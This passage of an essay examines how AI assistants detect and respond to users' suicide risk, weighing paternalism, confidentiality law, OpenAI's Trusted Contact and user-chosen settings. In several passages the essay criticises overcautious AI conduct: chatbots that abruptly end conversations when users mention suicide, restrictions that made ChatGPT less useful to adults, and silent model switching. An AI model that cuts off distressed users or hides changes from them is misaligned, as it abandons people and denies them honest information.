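Police should not visit the man with a plan, discussed earlier, if the assistant has only his questions about the dog and the letter. Most people who ask such questions are in no danger, and the assistant hasn't yet asked him anything. If it does ask, and he replies that he will kill himself that night and wants no help, then the threat is explicit, a milder step has failed, and nobody has established that he is thinking clearly. A friend who received that message would probably call for help, and would be right to.

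OpenAI's apparent policy of never making such a call for an adult therefore goes further than respect for autonomy requires. It is still a reasonable default while nobody knows how often these visits save a life or cause harm. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that reported self-harm to the police. Any exception should cover only explicit statements of intent to act within hours, and the company should try to send a mental-health crisis team, where one exists, before the police.

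### Why a therapist may break confidence

Clinicians already intervene against patients' wishes, so their rules are an obvious model. The best-known case involving danger to others began in 1969, when Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they questioned him and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

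After Prosenjit Poddar killed Tatiana Tarasoff, her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. This may mean warning that person or telling the police. A report to the police may not be enough, since in this case they spoke to Poddar before the killing and misjudged him.

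In 1978 a California appeals court, in *Bellah v. Greenspoon*, declined to extend therapists' duty to warn to a case where the patient was a danger only to herself. Therapists still have to take reasonable care of suicidal patients, and the American Psychological Association's ethics code lets psychologists disclose information without consent to protect a client from harm if the law permits it. The rules differ between US states, and many permit disclosure without requiring it, so Axios oversimplified when it wrote that a human therapist would have been required to report that Sophie Rottenberg was a danger to herself.

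The power to disclose comes with obligations. Steigerwald, Burghardt and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems in Text-Based Online Counselling*, find that the same code also protects privacy, informed consent and accountability. Psychologists must normally explain the limits of confidentiality at the start, so clients know what could lead to disclosure before they say anything. Therapists can lose their licenses, patients can complain to a licensing board or sue, and a court can review an involuntary commitment.

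A company that runs an AI assistant could copy some of this. It could easily tell users, before they confide in ChatGPT or Claude, who might read the conversation and what could happen next. It could let users see a risk estimate and dispute it, as OpenAI already lets them appeal a ban. But it can't easily copy the relationship between therapist and patient. A therapist who breaks confidence has usually met the patient and can go on treating them afterward, while a reviewer at OpenAI hasn't met the user and will probably never learn what happened to them.

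An AI company that deliberately scans millions of private conversations for signs of an emergency needs rules closer to a clinic's than to a bystander's. A company might answer that a bystander needs no license to call for help when a stranger is in danger. That comparison works for the man who announces that he will die that night, but not for the search that precedes most flags, because a bystander comes across an emergency by accident and sees it directly.

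### The dispute over treating adults as adults

In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) that the company's principles were in conflict. OpenAI would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. For adults, the internal rule was "Treat our adult users like adults", according to Quartz. OpenAI said ChatGPT should not give suicide instructions by default, but should help an adult write a story in which a character dies by suicide.

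THE Journal's *OpenAI Developing Teen Version of ChatGPT with Parental Controls* (2025) quotes Altman promising adults freedom "as far as possible without causing harm". How much freedom that allows depends on whose harm counts. If only harm to others counts, the promise is close to Mill's principle. But if it also covers harm to the user, OpenAI could override almost any dangerous choice and still claim to be following its rule.

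Less than two weeks later, users noticed that ChatGPT's router was sending some of their messages to a different model without notice. Many of those who complained were paying subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model whose warmth they liked. They objected that the company was supervising adults who had only talked about their feelings.

Users' strongest complaint was about the secrecy. Switching models is a mild step that may well improve the reply, but people can't object to a change they don't know about, and OpenAI could easily have added a one-line notice. It might have worried that a notice would embarrass someone in distress or make them feel diagnosed. It could have avoided this by saying that the model had changed without commenting on the user's mental state.

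Users have a weaker claim to a particular model, since a company may withdraw or change its product. GPT-4o had also given OpenAI reason for concern about distressed users. But overriding a user's choice of model because of how they seem to feel is different from withdrawing the model for everyone. Feinberg (1971) warned in *Legal Paternalism* that adults treated as children will in time become like children. Switching models for one reply is unlikely to do that, but users who learn that sad topics get more guarded answers may stop raising them.

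In October 2025 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, that this had made it less useful for many people without such problems, and that the company would relax the restrictions in most cases. A day later he added that OpenAI would treat users in a mental health crisis very differently from other users. An adult's freedom to use ChatGPT then depends on whether the software classifies them as being in crisis. A novelist could lose some of that freedom if the software mistakes a character's despair for the novelist's own.

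Under its 2026 policies, OpenAI asks for an adult's consent before alerting a friend, but applies milder measures, such as safety summaries, without asking. This is broadly consistent with a proportionality test. However, users can't inspect the summaries, so they can't tell when a mild measure has become a lasting judgment about them.

Some families want companies to do much more. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who killed himself at 23 in July 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI that November. They asked the court to make ChatGPT end conversations about suicide automatically and to require reports to emergency contacts when users express suicidal thoughts. Cholbi observes that many clinicians also presume that suicidal people need protecting from themselves.

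The families know the harm that can follow when nobody intervenes, which the philosophical arguments can obscure. But a rule that required a report whenever someone expressed suicidal thoughts would also apply to the bereaved woman, who has no plan. Nobody can know whether a report would have saved Shamblin, and mandatory reporting might have led some of those who died to say less, because so many people hide suicidal thoughts for fear of the consequences.

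In August 2025, OpenAI said it was exploring a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT before a crisis became acute. This idea is more promising because such help could come earlier than an alert without overriding anyone's wishes.

### Protecting the company and abandoning the user

Critics also suspect that companies intervene to protect themselves from lawsuits. If that were the only motive, the intervention wouldn't be paternalism by Dworkin's definition, because it wouldn't be for the user's good. Feinberg would call it nonbenevolent paternalism, which means treating adults like children for the benefit of others, and he notes that people generally think it blameworthy.

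The timing gives the charge some support, since OpenAI expanded its detection after families sued and the press reported deaths. But mixed motives are normal. Dworkin mentions a Rhode Island court that upheld a motorcycle helmet law partly because injured riders might cost the public money, and the helmets protected the riders just as well. Similarly, a helpline number is just as useful to a suicidal user if a lawyer recommended including it.

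A company's motive for intervening matters more when it changes what the company does. A company concerned mainly with lawsuits would favor responses that are easy to document, such as banners and refusals, and would have little reason to find out whether they helped. It might also avoid reading conversations closely, since knowing about a danger could make it liable for ignoring it. Publishing the outcomes of its interventions and its false alarms would be good evidence that a company cares about more than its legal position, because a company that didn't would be unlikely to want such a record.

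The opposite accusation is that companies abandon people when a conversation becomes difficult. Steigerwald and colleagues describe Tess, a mental-health chatbot that ends a session when a user expresses suicidal intent. They also cite research in which safety guardrails on the companion app Replika abruptly cut off sensitive conversations and frustrated users. Saltz and Leibowicz quote researchers who call such "hard stops" a possible missed opportunity, even when they include a helpline number.

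Ending a conversation can protect the company from a damaging transcript while abandoning the user. It also fails the proportionality test, because an assistant can refuse a dangerous request and keep talking. The Shamblin family's request for automatic endings is understandable if the family believes that the conversation itself was doing the damage, and an assistant that has begun to encourage suicide should certainly stop doing so. But a person who has just admitted wanting to die, perhaps for the first time, has a strong claim to have the conversation continue.

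## Settings that leave the choice to the user

A company can avoid some disputes about paternalism by asking adults in advance what they would want it to do in a crisis. The most prominent example in an AI assistant is OpenAI's Trusted Contact, launched in May 2026.

### How Trusted Contact works

The user enters one adult's name, email address and, preferably, phone number in ChatGPT's settings. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. The feature stays inactive until they do. If they decline or don't reply, the user can choose someone else.

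Nothing more happens unless OpenAI's monitoring software detects talk of self-harm that may indicate a serious safety concern. ChatGPT then tells the user that it may notify their contact and suggests ways for the user to get in touch first. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation, aiming to finish within an hour. If they think the concern may be serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message.

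OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* includes a sample of this message. The contact learns that the user discussed suicide in a worrying way but sees none of the conversation. The message asks the contact to check in and warns that the software may have misread the user. It also advises calling the emergency services if the contact fears for the user's immediate safety, so a user who agreed only to a friend's phone call could still get a visit from the police.

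Users get more warning of a Trusted Contact review than of most human reviews. OpenAI promises not to send a conversation to reviewers or notify the contact unless the user has seen the warning. This promise presumably covers only Trusted Contact reviews, since the company also reviews conversations for threats to other people. OpenAI doesn't say whether a user who sees the warning can stop the review by explaining what they meant.

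Only the notification in OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature is clearly opt-in. The company's announcement and help page mention no way to turn off the monitoring. OpenAI was already searching for talk of suicide before the feature existed, so declining it probably affects who is told about a flag but doesn't stop the monitoring.

NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) describes how hard Trusted Contact is to find. The reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a prompt about it. A colleague who created a new account didn't get one either, and when she asked about the feature by voice, ChatGPT suggested she was thinking of a different app. OpenAI said the feature doesn't yet work with voice. In typed conversations, ChatGPT may suggest it to someone who seems suicidal and very distressed.

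That is a poor time to make the suggestion. Holly Wilcox, the suicide prevention researcher, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who tried it, found the steps simple but thought they might be harder to follow if she were very upset.

OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" of the feature but gave no numbers. The most useful number would be the share of users flagged for suicide risk who have an active contact, because the feature can't help the rest.

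### Controls over what the software infers

OpenAI could also let users adjust how readily the software raises a flag. A novelist might turn the sensitivity down, and someone recovering from a suicide attempt might turn it up. No major assistant appears to offer its users this kind of control, but developers already have it. OpenAI's moderation tool gives developers a self-harm score and lets them choose the threshold, and Microsoft's Azure service lets business customers set how severe self-harm content must be before the filter blocks it.

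Adjustable detection sensitivity would spare people who write about dark subjects many false alarms, but a person's risk can change after they choose a setting. A novelist might turn detection down while doing well and forget to turn it back up if their mental health worsens. Applying the setting to only one project, or having it expire after a few months, would reduce that danger.

Companies may also fear a lawsuit from the family of someone who turned detection down. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* that governments could give legal protection to developers who show that they follow agreed guidelines for crisis support. Several of the researchers work or have worked for Microsoft, which would benefit from such protection. Still, without it a company has little reason to offer any setting that makes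 its software less cautious.

A separate switch could stop the software from combining information across conversations, which turning off ChatGPT's ordinary memory doesn't do. This would prevent the software from turning several innocent questions into a conclusion about the person who asked them, but it would also remove most of the benefit of safety summaries. A milder option would let the software connect conversations only to decide whether to ask the user a question, without storing a judgment or alerting anyone.

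Users could also have the right to see, correct and delete what the software has inferred. In ChatGPT, this would give them the same control over safety summaries that they already have over ordinary memories. Varadarajan and colleagues propose summaries that users could inspect, correct or delete, and take to a therapist or a trusted person.

Seeing an inference can also hurt users. *The Agony of Opacity* (2025), which applies ideas from mental health care to chatbot design, warns that showing users a model's intermediate reasoning could overwhelm them or make them feel pathologized. Showing the evidence instead of the label might help. The bereaved woman could easily check a note that on March 3 she wrote about not wanting to wake up, but from the label "moderate suicide risk" she would learn only that a machine had judged her.

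Deletion can also be harmful, because a suicidal user could erase an accurate warning. American patients whose request to correct their medical records is denied can have a statement of disagreement added. An assistant could similarly attach the user's explanation to a disputed safety summary, so that anyone who used the summary later would see both.

### Detection that tells the company less

If the software ran on the user's phone, it could display a helpline number without sending the company a score. This is technically realistic for a simple classifier, since the embedding model that Varadarajan and colleagues used to search Reddit is small enough to run on an ordinary phone. Apple already offers adults an optional warning about nude images that works this way. The phone analyzes the image, and Apple doesn't learn the result.

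The privacy gain would be smaller for an assistant. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI would still receive the conversation, though not a separate record marking the user as suicidal. A small model would probably make more mistakes than a large one, and the company would find those mistakes harder to measure. Human review would also require the phone to send something out, which it could do only after asking the user.

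A company can measure how common crises are, and whether an update has made them more common, without identifying anyone. Anthropic's Clio system, for example, has Claude summarize conversations and group them by subject, and analysts see only groups above a minimum size.

Detection on the phone could go further by using randomized response, a survey technique that the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965. In one version, each phone runs the classifier and then tosses a virtual coin. On heads, it reports the true result. On tails, it tosses again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. If p is the share of users whom the classifier flags, then:

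share of "yes" reports = p/2 + 1/4

If p is 0.15%, 25.075% of phones would report "yes", and fewer than one in 200 of those reports would come from a flagged user. A leaked "yes" would therefore reveal almost nothing about anyone, but the company could still recover p by subtracting 25 percentage points from the total share of "yes" reports and doubling the result.

This works only with very large numbers of users. With a million users, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.17 percentage points, larger than the 0.15% being measured. With 100 million, it would be about 0.017 points, small enough to detect a rise to 0.18%. The result would still include the classifier's false alarms. Apple and Google have used related methods to collect statistics from phones and browsers, but no assistant company appears to use them to count crises.

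Aggregate-only monitoring protects privacy well but can't help the person typing. It could show OpenAI that a new model was making more people suicidal, but not which people needed immediate help.

### Asking the user, and offering a choice of helpline

An assistant can avoid much of the guesswork by asking. Kaveladze and colleagues say chatbots that detect signs of a crisis should ask users directly about their risk and then respond in proportion to it. They base this on the gatekeeper role described earlier, which a teacher or religious leader might fill. The assistant might also help the user write a safety plan or practice a call to a crisis line.

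A 2014 review of 13 studies by Dazzi and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who were asked about suicide. This is evidence against the worry that asking will put the idea into someone's head. The questions in those studies came from people or questionnaires, so the effect of a chatbot's question is less certain.

When an assistant asks about a user's mental state instead of relying on an inference, the user can decline to disclose it. Asking misses some cases, because many people hide suicidal thoughts. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had used conversational AI in a mental health crisis, includes someone who asked about their own conditions as if they were another person's. An assistant could respect that choice by answering the question and offering to talk if any of it was personal. All the leading assistants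 can do this, but some rarely asked in the tests described earlier.

Unlike some crisis lines, Trans Lifeline, a peer support line run by trans people in the US and Canada, does not call the emergency services without the caller's consent. Fear of the police put off many of Koko's users, so an assistant that explained each line's policy might persuade more people to call.

The disadvantage is that a caller who loses consciousness can't consent. A line that waits for permission may therefore lose someone whom another line would have saved, though that person might never have contacted a line that doesn't wait. No study seems to have compared how many callers survive under each policy. Until one does, the assistant should tell users how the lines differ and let them choose. No major assistant appears to let users set this preference in advance.

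### Instructions written while well

A psychiatric advance directive records the treatment and support a person wants if a crisis leaves them unable to decide. It may also describe their early signs of relapse and what helps them cope.

*Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports the best recent trial. It enrolled 394 adults in France who had schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder and had been hospitalized involuntarily within the past year. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to be given a psychiatric advance directive form and offered help from a peer worker, someone with their own experience of mental illness. The others received information about directives and could choose to write one.

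Over the next year, 27.0% of the first group had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the second. The share of people admitted at all, voluntarily or not, did not clearly differ between the two French groups. The program may therefore have affected whether admissions were compulsory more than how many people were admitted. Tinland and colleagues also cite an analysis of five earlier trials, in which advance statements reduced the risk of compulsory admission by 25%.

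The directive itself may not have made the difference. In the first group, 53 people had a compulsory admission, about 25 fewer than if the group had matched the second group's rate. But only 29 people in the first group used their directive in a crisis, and it was followed in 22 cases. Talking the plan through with a peer worker may have helped on its own, and a form in ChatGPT's settings would not reproduce that. Everyone involved also knew which group each person was in, which could have influenced admission decisions.

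An assistant has an advantage over paper because it could hold a user's instructions in the same place where a crisis becomes visible. *Integration of Psychiatric Advance Directives Into the Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Record* argues that training and support are not enough to make psychiatric advance directives accessible in a crisis, and proposes digital ones.

MindSite News' *AI Fuels Psychosis. Here's How Therapists Can Help Clients Protect Themselves* (2025) describes a "digital safety plan" for people who have had psychotic episodes. The person works with a clinician to record the themes and warning signs of earlier delusions, and permits the assistant to intervene gently if these return. The person can also write a message for the assistant to show them then. *The Agony of Opacity* proposes similar opt-in directives, in which users describe their signs of crisis and ask for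 help such as reality-checking or encouragement to call a particular friend.

No major assistant appears to offer this as a dedicated feature. A user can write such a message in ChatGPT's custom instructions, but OpenAI doesn't promise that the model will use it at the right moment.

### When the later self disagrees

Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder tells an assistant to question her if she stops sleeping and starts planning a business. Six months later, after three hours of sleep, she has a business plan and tells the assistant to forget the instruction. She gave that instruction knowing her history, but her present self will live with the result, and she may simply have changed her mind.

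Psychiatry has a stronger kind of directive for this problem, the self-binding directive or Ulysses contract, in which people consent in advance to involuntary treatment. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that they cannot revoke the directive in the circumstances for which they wrote it. The Netherlands has had legal provisions for these directives since 2008, according to van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*.

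*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) draws on a British survey in which 77% of 932 people with bipolar disorder endorsed self-binding directives and 10% rejected them. Among supporters who explained their answer, 89% mentioned distorted thinking when unwell. Bad experiences of coercion don't seem to explain the opposition, since 36% of these supporters had been detained under mental health law, compared with 25% of the opponents who gave reasons.

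The survey may overstate support, because only about 6% of the people invited completed it and the question began by telling them that some people think such a statement is a good idea. Of the 65 opponents who explained their rejection, 26 (40%) said their thinking when unwell was valid. If they are right about themselves, a binding instruction would let an earlier decision override one they are competent to make now.

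A self-binding directive therefore needs someone to judge whether the person can still decide. Clinicians can at least attempt this, but nobody has shown that an assistant can. An assistant should not enforce an instruction against a user's present wishes merely because it infers that the user may be manic. It could still show the woman her message once, ask whether she wants to keep the instruction, and respect her answer.

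Trusted Contact is an advance instruction that the user can cancel at any time. Within minutes of deciding to die, someone could remove their contact. OpenAI could prevent this by delaying removals by a day, but the delay would also affect users who have good reason to remove a contact quickly.

### Who enrolls, and who is pressured to

Few people write an advance directive just because they know they can. In the French trial, 54.6% of the people offered a peer worker wrote one, compared with 7.1% of those who only received information. If users have to find a setting for themselves, perhaps no more than 7% of them will use it.

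Changing the default can have a large effect. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people in an online experiment whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed, compared with 82% who remained donors when they had to opt out. A third group had no default and had to choose, and 79% of them agreed. Asking everyone produced nearly the same result as enrolling everyone, without relying on people's inattention.

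Trusted Contact can't be fully opt-out, because each user has to name the person they trust. But OpenAI could ask every adult to name someone or decline, as a doctor's office asks for an emergency contact. *The Agony of Opacity* suggests also offering a choice when a user first raises a mental health topic. The assistant could explain what it can and can't do and ask what kind of support the user wants. Many people like chatbots because they're easy to use, and too many questions could drive them away, so the request should be short and easy to skip.

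Who enrolls also affects how often alerts are correct. In the main example from the section on false alerts, 0.15% of users were in crisis in a given week and about 15% of alerts were correct. If people with a history of suicidal crises were especially likely to enroll, the weekly rate among enrolled users might be 3%, and about 79% of the same software's alerts would be correct. If mostly cautious, healthy people enrolled and the rate was 0.05%, about 6% would be correct. The 3% and 0.05% rates are invented, but they show why OpenAI can't judge the feature's accuracy from figures for all users.

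People at greatest risk may not sign up even if the assistant asks. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide believe they burden others, and that those who have never told anyone may be reluctant to sign up. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 16.3% of participants used AI as their only support, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Some of them may have nobody to name. The feature would be more useful to them if they could name a peer worker or counselor who had agreed to the role.

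Other people may enroll because someone makes them. A controlling husband could insist on being his wife's contact and then learn whenever she had written about suicide, perhaps because of him. He would not see her messages, but he could demand that she show them. According to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*, a contact receives a notice when the user removes them, so she couldn't remove him without his knowing. Because each account allows only one contact, she couldn't add a friend as well.

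OpenAI could reduce this risk by not telling contacts when a user removes them, though some well-meaning contacts would then wrongly believe that they would still hear about a crisis. It could also ask users privately, from time to time, whether they still want the same contact. Neither measure would stop a partner who checks the user's phone, which is a good reason never to make enrollment a condition of using the assistant.

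The case for opt-out settings is stronger when no other person learns anything about the user. A helpline number that appears by default, and that users can dismiss or turn off, reaches people who would never have signed up for it. Human review and notifications to other people should be opt-in, because a user can't take back what another person has read.

### What users want

Surveys don't show a simple preference for more or less intervention. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six replies to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves and partly want to. The most popular reply acknowledged the person and then showed standard crisis resources. Participants were divided on immediately connecting the person to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

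The researchers also scored each participant's preference for the three replies that offered resources or a handoff over the three that continued the conversation. Scores could range from −3 to +3, with positive values favoring resources or a handoff. The average was +1.30 among people without suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those who had had them, and +0.07 among those with two or more signs of high risk. So the people at highest risk were evenly split, not opposed to outside help, and any single fixed response would go against the wishes of many of them.

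On a five-point scale of importance, participants gave transparency about the limits of privacy an average of 4.34, crisis detection 4.16, and being asked what kind of help they wanted 4.07. An assistant that explained its monitoring before people confided in it would meet more of these wishes than one that monitored them silently.

Other research suggests that many people want help if they can choose it in advance. Whiteside's organization runs peer support groups for people who have had suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt. In its focus groups, participants said they would like to choose a trusted contact while they were thinking clearly. Kaveladze and colleagues cite a survey of US adults who had used a chatbot during a crisis. Most wanted as much help as possible, including referrals, and worried less about possible harms. The people in these studies were willing to talk to researchers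 about their crises, so they may be more open to help than people who tell nobody.

### The three users choose their settings

Suppose an assistant offered all these settings and asked each of the three users from the first section to choose.

| | Novelist | Bereaved woman | Man with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Low for the novel, normal elsewhere | Normal | Never changed |
| Connecting conversations | Off | On, but only to prompt a question | Turned off two weeks ago |
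| Trusted contact | None | A friend | None |
| Advance instruction | None | Contact the friend only if she mentions a plan | None |
| Likely result | Few false alarms | A question, and no alert | No response |

The novelist can finish the chapter without seeing a banner or being switched to another model. If the novelist becomes depressed, the assistant can still notice explicit statements in other conversations, but it may miss a slow decline that shows only across several conversations.

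The bereaved woman chooses a friend as her contact because her sister is grieving too. When she writes that she would rather not wake up, the assistant asks whether she has thought about ending her life. She answers that she hasn't and that mornings are hard. Nobody else hears about this because she told the assistant, in a calmer week, to message her friend only if she mentions a plan. Trusted Contact doesn't currently let users set a condition like this.

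The settings help the man least. He turned off the connections between conversations because he didn't want anyone to stop him, so the assistant answers his questions about the dog and the letter as separate requests. He may die because the company respects his choice. But if it ignored the setting whenever it suspected danger, the setting wouldn't work, and people who learned this would have less reason to trust the other settings.

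A better chance to help him came earlier. If the assistant had asked him two years ago, when he was well, he might have named an old friend and written a message to himself. He could still have canceled both. If he had left the connections on, the assistant could have remarked that he seemed to be putting his affairs in order and asked whether he was thinking about suicide. He would have had to answer, though he could have lied or explained that he was moving abroad.
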